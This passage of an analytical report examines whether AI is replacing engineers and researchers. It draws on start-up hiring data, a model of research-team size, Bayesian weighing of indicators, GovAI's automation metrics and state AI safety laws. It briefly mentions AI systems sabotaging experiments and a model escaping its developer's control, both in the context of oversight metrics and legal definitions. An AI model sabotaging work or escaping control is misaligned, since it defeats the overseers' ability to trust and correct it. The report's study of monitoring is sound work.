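In Oi's theory, a company whose engineers are losing value stops hiring long before it dismisses anyone. Most of Anthropic's staff are recent hires, which suggests its engineers have not been losing value. Managers who like large teams could also be the reason for the hiring. But that doesn't explain as easily why researchers at OpenAI would give up only 40% of their colleagues to keep their AI agents, even though they would share chips with fewer people if their teams shrank.

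A company that expects to automate its engineers' work soon has less time to recover the cost of recruiting them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the earlier example, a company spread the $100,000 cost of recruiting an engineer over four years, so an engineer on $200,000 had to add $225,000 a year. If the company hired the engineer in October 2026 and expected to need them only until March 2028, it would have to recover the $100,000 in 17 months, and the engineer would have to add about $271,000 a year. A company that keeps hiring despite such a target either gets a lot from its recruits almost immediately or doesn't expect an automated researcher to make them redundant.

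## Do new companies and research teams need fewer people?

A company that starts today has no staff left over from before AI and no managers with large teams to protect, so most reasons for keeping surplus people don't apply to it. If established software firms employ many of their engineers out of inertia, new firms doing the same work should need far fewer.

If the programmers at the ten-programmer firm are the bottleneck (situation B), a new firm that wants to ship the same 200 features a year also has to hire ten. If most of them are redundant (situation C), the new firm can hire two and ship 192. Comparing headcounts this way only works if the two firms have similar output. In situation B, a new firm with customers for only 100 features would hire five, and an outsider who didn't know its output might wrongly conclude that the older firm was overstaffed.

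New firms were small before AI too, because they have fewer customers and no old code to maintain. A fairer comparison is therefore between start-ups now and start-ups of the same age a few years ago, with older companies as a check on whatever else has changed.

### Hiring at start-ups and large companies

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) uses the venture capital firm's own database of careers to compare hiring in the latest 12 months with hiring in 2019, at both large companies and start-ups. SignalFire's head of research, Asher Bantock, considers 2019 the last typical year before the pandemic, according to IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*. The large companies are 12 well-known technology firms, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The start-ups all have money from one of the top 100 venture investors and closed an early funding round in the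 previous four years.

| Change in hiring since 2019 | Large technology companies | Early-stage start-ups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | −25% | −4% |
| Engineers | −11% | +7% |
| Product managers | −39% | +2% |
| Marketing staff | −36% | −18% |
| Designers | −48% | −22% |
| New graduates | about −65% | about −76% |

Engineers' share of hires at the large companies rose from 46% to 55%, but only because hiring for other jobs fell by about 37% on these figures, more than engineering hiring did.

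If AI could replace most engineers, start-ups would have little reason to hire them. Suppose a start-up that would have hired ten engineers in 2019 now needs two. Start-ups as a group could hire 7% more engineers only if there were more than five times as many start-ups, which is hard to believe of a group defined by 100 investors. But the total could easily mask a smaller change. If there were a third more start-ups and each hired 20% fewer engineers, total hiring would still rise by about 7%. SignalFire doesn't publish the number of start-ups, and it warns that their teams are shrinking even as hiring recovers.

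Bantock attributes this to engineers' constant backlog of work, which gives them more to do when they become more productive. That is situation B with customers who want more output. But many of these start-ups are too old to show clearly whether new companies need fewer people. A company that raised money in 2023 may have hired its first engineers in 2019.

Start-ups have cut graduate hiring even more than large companies have, and their cuts are more informative. A large company might stop hiring beginners because it already has too many people, but a start-up has no such surplus. This suggests that beginners' work has become less valuable, as does the payroll evidence on young workers. It doesn't prove it, because SignalFire also found that the number of experienced candidates per opening was the highest in the last decade, so a start-up can often hire a senior engineer instead. Some graduates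 have also started their own companies. Computer science graduates from leading American universities were twice as likely to call themselves founders in 2025 as in 2022.

### Staff in the first year

Payroll records, unlike hiring totals, show how many people new firms employ. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company Gusto to compare firms started in 2023 with those started in 2024. In information and professional services, which include software, the 2024 firms had about 6% fewer employees after 12 months. The difference was about 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and around 10% in other large technology hubs. Other industries showed no significant difference.

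That pattern fits AI better than it fits a general slowdown. Bowen calls 6% a conservative estimate, because interest rates began to fall in late 2024, which should have encouraged hiring. The firms that started in 2023 also had ChatGPT, so the comparison misses any earlier effect.

But the average can fall even if no firm needs fewer people. Suppose 100 firms start one year with five employees each. The next year, 100 identical firms start, plus eight with one employee each, perhaps because AI made it easier to start a business. Average staff drops from 5 to 4.7, or 6%. Even if AI caused the whole difference, 6% or 16% is far less than the 80% that the two-person firm would imply. But the later firms turned a year old during 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now.

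Start-ups with outside investors have shrunk more. *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* (Neville, Dowd and Steinfeld, 2026) uses data from Carta, which makes software that companies use to manage their shares. Between 2023 and 2025, the average number of employees fell from 53 to 45 at companies at Series B, a fairly early funding round, and by 29%, to 131, at companies at the later Series D. The median company at the seed stage, the earliest, had four employees.

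Hiring fell further in Carta's data than in SignalFire's. Companies on Carta hired 65% fewer people in January 2026 than in January 2022, and fewer than in any January since 2018. Hiring by SignalFire's start-ups fell 44%, from 71% above its 2019 level at the 2022 peak to 4% below that level. Part of the gap may come from the investors SignalFire selected. Carta's latest figures may also still rise, because companies often record new employees late.

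### Businesses with no employees

Americans filed a record 3.23 million applications to start businesses in the first half of 2026, according to Business Report's *America’s startup boom is real, but it’s not creating as many jobs*. The Census Bureau expects only 5.7% of them to lead to a business with a payroll within a year. Applications that gave a date for paying the first wages fell by 18.6%, but the bureau projects 14.9% more businesses with a payroll from the 2026 applications than from those in 2025. The projection is presumably based on how earlier applicants behaved, in which case it would not reflect a recent change in founders' plans.

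Few of these businesses provide much evidence about automation. *Small business creation is booming* (Barber, 2026) describes a marketing graduate who opened a boutique after applying for more than 100 jobs, and lists side jobs and fear of layoffs among the other reasons for the boom. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that solo filings have doubled since 2019, but the number of full-time owners is flat.

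Data on new workplaces with employees go back further, and they show that the shift towards very small workplaces began long before AI could write useful code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counts 338,000 new establishments in the last quarter of 2025, with 1,006,000 jobs, or about three each. An establishment is usually a single location, so a new supermarket branch counts too. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that new establishments with one or two employees multiplied during the pandemic, while fewer larger ones open now than in the early 1990s.

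Part of the shift may come from which employers the bureau counts. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026) finds that the bureau's figures include a large and growing number of employers that provide care to elderly and disabled people, while the Census Bureau leaves those employers out. Including them substantially changes the measured sizes of American workplaces.

### Small companies that make different things

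*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) offers better evidence that AI encourages small companies. It compares small areas with more and fewer AI skills before and after ChatGPT's release. Areas with more AI skills gained about 51,000 additional small firms a quarter in total, but larger firms started there less often. Areas that were strong in other kinds of innovation had no comparable increase. The new firms also had fewer shareholders, so founders may have needed less money as well as less help.

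These small firms may not do the same work as larger ones. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports that the number of new ventures rose by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release, and that by 2025 the number with a single founder had grown nearly 90% more than the number with a team. Teams still led among the top-ranked products. This is some evidence that good products still need several people, although promising ideas also attract co-founders. If AI lets one person build a simple app that nobody would have built before, the average company gets smaller even though a bank's software department needs as many engineers as before.

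A start-up can also use people it doesn't employ, such as freelance designers, testing agencies and outside accountants. The 22% fall in designers hired by start-ups could reflect such contracts as well as AI.

Funding is a particular problem when interpreting Carta's figures, because team sizes fell after the end of a funding boom in which start-ups hired as fast as they could. A start-up with less cash hires fewer people, even if more would be worth hiring. It may also close and drop out of the average. Suppose five start-ups have 12 employees each and five have four, for an average of eight. If four of the larger ones and one of the smaller ones run out of money and close, the survivors average 5.6 employees. The average has fallen by 30%, about the same as Carta found at Series D, even though no surviving company has shrunk.

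Survivorship can also bias the figures upwards. Start-ups that fail to find customers never reach Series B, so the companies that get there are the ones with a reason to hire.

### A model of research teams

Research groups, like new companies, can adjust their size without dismissing anyone. Many of their members are students or postdoctoral researchers on short contracts, so a group can grow or shrink within a few years. It is less obvious whether AI should make groups larger or smaller.

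Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgement, and team members who carry out the work. AI takes over a share σ of the tasks, at a fraction *r* of what a person would cost. Each piece of work becomes cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it, but each piece also needs fewer people. The number of team members is proportional to

(1 − σ) × (1 − (1 − *r*)σ)^(−1/(1 − β)),

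where β measures how strongly output depends on the volume of work as opposed to the leader's judgement. The first factor is the share of tasks left for people, and the rest is the growth in volume. If *r* is smaller than β, the team grows until σ reaches (β − *r*)/(β(1 − *r*)), then shrinks.

The table applies the formula to a leader and ten other team members, using Fourie's benchmark values of 0.6 for β and 0.1 for *r*. The last column assumes the leader has a fixed budget, whereas Fourie assumes the leader can pay for any work worth doing.

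| Tasks AI does | Volume of work | Team members | Team members on a fixed budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 22 | 9 |
| 75% | 17 | 42 | 8 |
| 93% | 93 | 65 | 4 |
| 98% | 209 | 42 | 2 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 0 |

The team has 42 members when AI does 75% of the tasks and again when it does 98%, so its size alone doesn't show how far automation has gone. The team also grows only if somebody pays for more research. Most academic laboratories depend on grants, and on a fixed grant the team shrinks from the start. Whether or not funding grows, the work stops without the team until AI can do every task, because each project needs all of its tasks done.

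If some tasks will always need a person, the team may never shrink. With the benchmark values, it never does if people must do more than about 7% of the tasks. If they must do 90%, the team would end up 14% larger than it began. To compare fields, Fourie scored 3,600 abstracts by how much physical work the research involved, such as experiments, field trips or treating patients. Algebra and number theory scored zero, as did theoretical computer science, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9. Physical work is a rough proxy for work that needs a person, since choosing a problem in mathematics might also need one.

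Mathematics should therefore reach the peak early. By mid-2026, a public ledger listed dozens of open problems that AI had fully resolved. Fourie argues that one researcher directing AI can now finish work that used to require collaborators.

To date the peak, Fourie assumes that AI covers a share *a*/(*a* + *h*) of tasks, where *a* is METR's time horizon and *h* is the length of a typical research task. At METR's latest figure of 27 hours, AI would cover 93% of tasks if the typical one takes two hours, but only 53% if it takes 24. His median date for the peak is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI immediately and mid-2028 if they take longer. If they never hand over more than a certain share of tasks, somewhere between 80% and 100%, a peak occurs in only about half of his simulations.

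Author counts don't yet show that AI is shrinking research teams. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025 and found no detectable difference in team size between researchers whose work is more physical and those whose work is less so. A provisional extension to June 2026 also found no difference. He didn't expect to see one so soon, because in an early 2026 survey of quantitative social scientists, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and most of those had started very recently.

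Other studies disagree about whether AI makes teams larger. *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse, 2026) linked AI use to larger teams, although well-funded groups may simply adopt AI sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who adopt AI publish more and lead projects earlier, but that research using AI tends to have smaller teams. Research from 2024 is weak evidence about the effects of today's agents.

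### What scientists do with the time they save

Scientists have so far mostly used AI to do more research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. At that rate, six scientists would save about 42 hours a week, roughly one full-time post. But the respondents put most of the time they saved back into research, so a laboratory that saves a post's worth of work doesn't necessarily employ one person fewer.

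About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The bottleneck explanation predicts this. For example, a chemist with twice as many promising compounds has more use for someone who can make and test them.

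A long backlog is weaker evidence if most of the ideas in it are poor, since AI can produce hypotheses with very little effort. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't measure the quality of the ideas, though he suspects many are worth considering. The scientists estimated their own hours saved, and they came from online panels in which frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

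Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a little over five left. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that academic scientists using ChatGPT followed about a third of their requests by asking it to clarify, check or revise its work, and did so more often when the request needed greater expertise. This kind of checking probably favours experienced researchers over new assistants, much as code review favours senior engineers.

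Author counts could easily miss a fall in the hiring of research assistants, who often aren't listed as authors. The number of advertised posts for assistants and postdoctoral researchers would show the change sooner, but it also depends on grants. A laboratory may leave an assistant's post unfilled because it lost a grant or because it now uses AI for data analysis.

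## Which indicators separate replacement from inertia?

An unfilled post is more informative when someone also records what happens to the work. If a laboratory loses an assistant, doesn't replace her and still finishes its projects on time, then AI or her colleagues could evidently take over her work. If the projects run late, the laboratory needed her and may have left the post empty only because a grant ran out.

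The table applies this reasoning to eight indicators in situations A to D. Each entry shows which way the indicator should move after a company adopts AI, if its funding and the wider economy stay the same. The last row instead compares new firms with established firms that have the same output.

| Indicator | A. AI changes little | B. AI complements staff | C. Redundant but retained | D. Replaced and shed | Who can observe it |
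| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount | Steady | Up if customers want more output, otherwise down | Steady or slowly down | Down | Anyone, roughly, from filings and career profiles |
| Hires | Steady | Up if customers want more output, otherwise down | Down sharply | Down, and stay down | Anyone, roughly, from job advertisements and profiles |
| Replacement hiring rate by role | About 1 | Above 1 for bottleneck roles, below 1 for automated ones | Below 1 in most roles | Below 1 until the cuts end | The company and its payroll processor |
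| Pay offered to new hires | Steady | Up | Flat | Flat or down | The company and applicants; the public in part |
| Output after unreplaced departures | Falls | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The company, or an auditor with access |
| Internal inference per researcher | Up a little | Up | Up | Up most | The company |
| Capital share | Up a little | Up | Up | Up most | The company; outsiders very roughly |
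| Staffing of new firms | Same | Same | Far smaller | Same | Payroll processors and investors |

Rising internal inference per researcher and a rising capital share help rule out A, because a company that gets little from AI has little reason to keep spending more on it. These two indicators barely distinguish B from C, however. Steady headcount doesn't even rule out A.

### What happens after people leave

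Suppose three programmers leave the firm of ten over a year and the firm replaces none of them. In B, each departure reduces output by 20 features a year, so output drops from 200 to 140. In C, it drops to 197. A firm in B would also be reluctant to leave those posts empty. So if a company leaves posts empty and its output barely falls, both facts favour C over B.

Improvements in AI during the year can hide the difference between B and C. If better agents raised each programmer's output in B from 20 features to 29, the remaining seven would ship 203, and the firm would look like C. Comparing the team with a similar one that lost nobody solves this. In B, a full team of ten would now ship 290, so the smaller team would be 30% behind, whereas in C the two teams would ship almost the same number.

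Resignations are a better test than layoffs because the company didn't choose who left. But it does choose which posts to refill, and it will tend to leave empty the ones with little work attached, perhaps because a project ended. An auditor could avoid this problem by looking at the period between a departure and the replacement's arrival, since recruiting takes months even when the company wants to fill the post as soon as possible. Colleagues can cover for a few months by postponing other work, so the auditor would need many such periods and would probably still underestimate the loss.

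The replacement hiring rate can mislead unless it is broken down by role. Suppose 20 engineers leave a company, ten who mostly wrote routine code and ten who designed systems. The company hires three people for routine coding and 15 for design. Its overall rate is 0.9, which looks like a slow decline. The separate rates are 0.3 and 1.5, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. If the company had surplus staff in both roles, both rates would be below one.

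Outsiders have trouble making this calculation for the leading AI companies. Many of their technical employees have the title "member of technical staff", so a career profile may not show what they do.

### What companies offer to new staff

High pay for new hires favours B, because a company with more engineers than it needs has no reason to outbid rivals for another. If each feature earns the ten-person firm $30,000, a programmer's yearly contribution rises from $300,000 before AI to $600,000 in B, but drops to $30,000 in C. A firm in C would lose money on anyone it hired at a salary of $200,000.

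Pay for existing staff is less informative than offers to new recruits, which more closely reflect what the company currently expects a person to add. A company may raise existing staff's pay to stop them leaving before a product launch, and much of that pay may be stock it granted years earlier.

The comparison has to be between offers for the same role and level of experience, or a shift towards senior hiring will look like a pay rise. The number of people hired also matters, because a company that needs only a few people to direct its agents may pay those few extremely well even though it has replaced everyone else. High offers to hundreds of engineers are therefore much better evidence for B than high offers to five.

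Some pay data are public. California, New York and Illinois require most employers to include a pay range in job advertisements, and the US Department of Labor publishes the wages that employers offer in applications for H-1B skilled-worker visas. Both sources leave out stock, which makes up most of Anthropic's personnel costs.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence. The probability of each situation before seeing the evidence is multiplied by the chance of seeing that evidence in that situation, and each product is then divided by the sum of all the products.

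The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider is studying a company that still has most of its engineers, so she leaves out D. She starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. Then she learns that the company hasn't replaced the engineers who left last year and that its output has held steady. She puts the chance of seeing this at 0.2 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.6 in C.

- A: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
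- B: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- C: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The total is 0.27, so the probability of C rises from 0.3 to 0.18 / 0.27, or about 0.67.

The result still depends on the starting probabilities. The evidence is strong, being six times as likely in C as in B, but someone who began with 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C would end with only about 0.35 for C. This is one reason experts with different models of research can see the same data and still disagree.

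Suppose the outsider learns that the company froze all hiring because it was short of cash. To see how much this weakens her conclusion, she can split each chance into the chance that the company leaves posts empty and the chance that output then holds steady.

| Situation | Posts left empty | Output then steady | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

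Output can hold steady in A and B if, for example, the remaining engineers work longer hours or the AI improves. A freeze leaves posts empty in every situation, so every entry in the first column becomes 1 and only the second column distinguishes the situations. Multiplying by the starting probabilities now gives 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.24 for C, so the probability of C is about 0.44 and that of B is about 0.37.

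If the outsider only suspects a freeze, and thinks it equally likely in all three situations, the probability of C lies in between. It is about 0.52 if the chance of a freeze is 50%.

She could also go wrong by counting the same fact twice. Suppose there was no freeze, and she notices that the company's job advertisements have fallen. A company that isn't replacing leavers will advertise fewer jobs whichever situation it is in. She has already counted the empty posts, so the advertisements add almost nothing, and the probability of C should stay at about 0.67. If she treated them as fresh evidence, with chances of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.75, she would wrongly raise it to 0.83. A falling headcount and an ageing workforce would also add little, since both follow from not hiring.

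Pay offers are more independent of the empty posts. Suppose the company still hires a few engineers and offers them far higher pay than it used to. She puts the chance of this at 0.2 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in C, so the probability of C falls from 0.67 to 0.49 and the probability of B rises to 0.41.

Evidence from AI companies is easy to double count, because a single new data centre can raise internal inference per researcher, experiments per researcher and the capital share.

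### GovAI's 14 metrics

Companies hold most of the figures needed for a real calculation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Five come from experiments, two from surveys, three from daily operations and four from how a company is organised.

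Ten of the metrics concern how far automation has gone. They include test scores, staff estimates of their own productivity, and AI's role in major decisions such as whether to launch a training run. The other four concern whether people can still catch AI mistakes and misbehaviour. One of them, for example, counts incidents in which AI systems sabotaged experiments.

One of the experimental metrics comes close to a removal test. It compares how well people alone, AI alone, and people and AI together perform the same research tasks. People's contribution is the gap between the mixed teams and AI alone, which should be large in B and small in C. Skilled researchers are expensive to recruit for such trials, and test tasks are tidier than real research. The result also depends on what people may do in the trial. If they only check the AI's work, a large gap shows that the checking is valuable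 but doesn't measure the value of their ideas.

Researcher time is easier to track continuously. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to classify what is on a researcher's screen as either research itself, such as designing experiments, or work with AI, such as writing prompts and reviewing output. They would regard a shift towards work with AI as strong evidence of automation. Such a shift would be evidence against A, but it wouldn't distinguish B from C, because people review AI output in both and surplus staff usually find something to do, as they did in the manufacturing plants described earlier.

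Time data are more useful when combined with another metric, the share of AI-generated work that has defects. Suppose researchers spend half their week reviewing 1,000 pieces of AI-written code. If they find 80 serious faults, the review is worth a lot. If they find one, the company could probably drop most of the review, unless that fault would have been disastrous. Chan and colleagues would record whether a human reviewed each piece of work and when someone found the fault. A company could then compare reviewed and unreviewed work, though it would first have to adjust for people's tendency to review the riskiest pieces.

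A breakdown of a company's compute use would show internal inference separately from training, experiments and service to customers. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with customer use to distinguish automation from growth. If both double, the company has probably just grown. If only internal inference doubles, increased automation is more likely. But a slump in customer demand would also change the ratio, even if researchers used AI no more than before.

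The capital share would count only research spending, so it would exclude the chips that serve customers and the sales staff, both of which make Anthropic's published accounts so hard to interpret. Combined with the distribution of compute, it would also show whether a rise in the share came from larger training runs or internal inference, but not whether the company was in B or C.

Permission lists record what AI may do without human approval, such as changing production code, starting a training run or releasing a model. If AI can start large training runs without approval, human approval can't be the bottleneck there. But a rule that requires approval can make a person necessary on paper, as union agreements did for firemen on diesel locomotives. Chan and colleagues note that approval may be perfunctory, and the list wouldn't show whether the approver ever turns anything down.

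None of the 14 metrics measures what happens to output when people leave, or how many leavers a company replaces. This is a serious gap for telling B from C. Filling it would take little work, because personnel departments already have employees' roles, salaries, and joining and leaving dates.

### Does falling headcount show automation?

Chan and colleagues list a decrease in headcount as a sign of more automation in their summary of the metric, but they heavily qualify this in their fuller discussion. They expect people to become more valuable before full automation, so headcount could stay high or even rise as long as some human activity, such as setting the direction of research, remains a bottleneck.

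The caveat is right, and it makes headcount a much less reliable measure of automation. If demand was strong enough, a company whose engineers each had only one task left, like the engineer described earlier, would keep hiring until that task was almost fully automated. Until then, anyone who used headcount to measure automation would have recorded a steady decline in it.

Something like this may already be happening at Anthropic. If its number of researchers has grown roughly as fast as its total staff, its research would look less automated than before on the headcount metric alone.

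A fall in headcount can also mislead, since a shortage of money or customers can cause one. It would be much stronger evidence of automation if the company's research budget grew over the same period and its models kept improving at least as fast as before, because money trouble and weak demand don't usually produce that combination.

Even then, the evidence would arrive late. Chan and colleagues describe many of their metrics as lagging indicators, which leave less time to respond once they change. They also warn that removing the final bottleneck could greatly speed up AI progress but hardly change the metrics, because AI would already be doing nearly everything else.

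The second part of the same metric, how performance varies between researchers, may work better. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating performance from salaries or from how much compute each researcher gets. If some people are much better than others at directing agents, the differences in performance should widen. Wider differences would favour B, since a company has little reason to pay more for skill at directing agents that don't need direction.

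### What three state laws require

Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Since then, New York has completed its law on the most capable AI models and Illinois has passed one. These laws and California's SB 53 require a good deal of disclosure, but about safety rather than automation.

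| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Usually every three months, confidential | Usually every three months, confidential | Usually every three months, confidential |
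| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Research headcount, compute by use, or extent of automation | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The main duties under California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk. The public can't request these summaries. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the changes to the bill.

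SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a model escaping its developer's control. A company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would therefore have to report on the risks it had assessed, but not on the replacement itself.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and must include any information the responsible state office requires. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make its own rules. The office might therefore be able to ask for staffing or compute figures, although the act doesn't mention them.

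The audits in Illinois could come closest. Neither of the other states requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted report. But the audit checks whether the company complied with the law's framework and reporting duties, so an auditor would have trouble justifying a request for payroll records to study which departing employees were not replaced.

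An auditor might still see some evidence on automation, because the companies' safety frameworks mention it. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's framework, which sets a "High" threshold at models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI compressing two years of earlier progress into one. An auditor could check how the companies decide whether they have crossed these thresholds. But both thresholds measure how much AI helps or speeds up research, and a company could cross either one even as its need for researchers grows.

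### Who else could collect the data

In its September 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The proposal dates from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. According to a summary of it that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation should develop standards for independent technical assessments of that progress.

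A requirement to track progress is useful only if the measure is good. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the June proposal as a list of obligations with unstated prerequisites. For example, reports would need common definitions before they could be compared. OpenAI counts an agent's running time in eight-hour workdays, while another company might count completed tasks, and neither figure would show whether staff were still needed.

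Others disagree about whether the law should require such figures and who should see them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers confidentially disclose the automation of their own research to the federal government. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers voluntary publication. It suggests that companies share how their research staff and AI use change over time, how often people review or intervene in each kind of task, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave.

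The Institute for Progress thinks concern about trade secrets is manageable, because leading companies probably already know most of what such figures would reveal about the field. That is plausible for general trends, but less so for a company's own split of compute, which Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive because it would show rivals the company's resources and productivity. The company with the most to hide would also be likely to stay out of a voluntary system.

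The Institute for Progress describes a bill before Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research. These reports would cover what the model can do, but not whether the company still needs its researchers.

Confidential reporting would make companies more willing to supply detailed figures, but the public couldn't check them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect industry-wide totals, but these could hide the most important cases. If internal inference takes 10% of research compute at each of five equally large companies, and one company raises its share to 50%, the industry average rises only to 18%. A regulator would therefore need each company's figures, even if it published only the average.

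An outside auditor with access to personnel and project records would be better than either for judging whether staff are redundant. The auditor could calculate the replacement hiring rate for each role and compare teams with long vacancies to similar teams without them, and nobody would have to publish an individual's pay or a company's research plans. METR's review of Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes grant deep access voluntarily but may keep much of the evidence from the public.

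A new American accounting standard may also help a little. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, it is due to require public companies to show in their annual accounts how much of each main category of expense is employee pay. If a company lists research as a category, outsiders will be able to see what share of it goes to staff, although stock pay will still distort the figure.

### Why companies might misreport

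Companies have reasons to exaggerate to investors how much work they have automated. An AI company that says its models do the company's engineering is also advertising those models to customers. An ordinary firm can present layoffs as a sign of progress. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruitment, and perhaps to omit weak ones. A company might not publish a trial in which people working with AI easily beat AI alone, because the result could undermine claims about what agents can do.

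Chan and colleagues warn that companies could instead understate automation to regulators for fear of government intervention. Individual researchers may also understate it, because admitting that AI made an important decision could hurt their reputation.

Companies that lie to investors about AI can be penalized. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties totaling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. The state safety laws prohibit a narrower range of false statements. SB 53 covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, so an exaggerated claim about how much code AI writes would probably fall outside it.

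Companies can mislead more safely by choosing which true figures to publish than by publishing false ones. A company could truthfully tell investors that AI writes 90% of its code and regulators that people still step in on most long tasks. A figure can also be exact but leave unclear what it measures, such as Claude's share of "contributions" to Anthropic's code, where "contributions" is undefined.

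Statements that go against a company's interest with its audience deserve more weight. OpenAI sells coding agents, so its report that they often need human intervention on long tasks is more credible than a boast would have been. Its warnings to policymakers about rapid automation are less clearly against its interest, because they also advertise its models and, according to the summary that Zvi quotes, OpenAI's June proposal would override state laws on the same risks.

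Companies so far seem to have had little to fear from high automation figures, since no state law imposes duties based on them. That could change if the government takes up a proposal from the Institute for Progress to prepare thresholds for automated AI research, which would give companies that cross them an incentive to move people and compute to other work. A company close to a threshold would have a reason to classify internal inference as training, or to have someone approve whatever its agents propose.

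A company might keep researchers it no longer needs to look less automated than it is. Headcount and pay are harder to fake than survey answers because the company has to spend money on them. But 1,000 surplus engineers at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.
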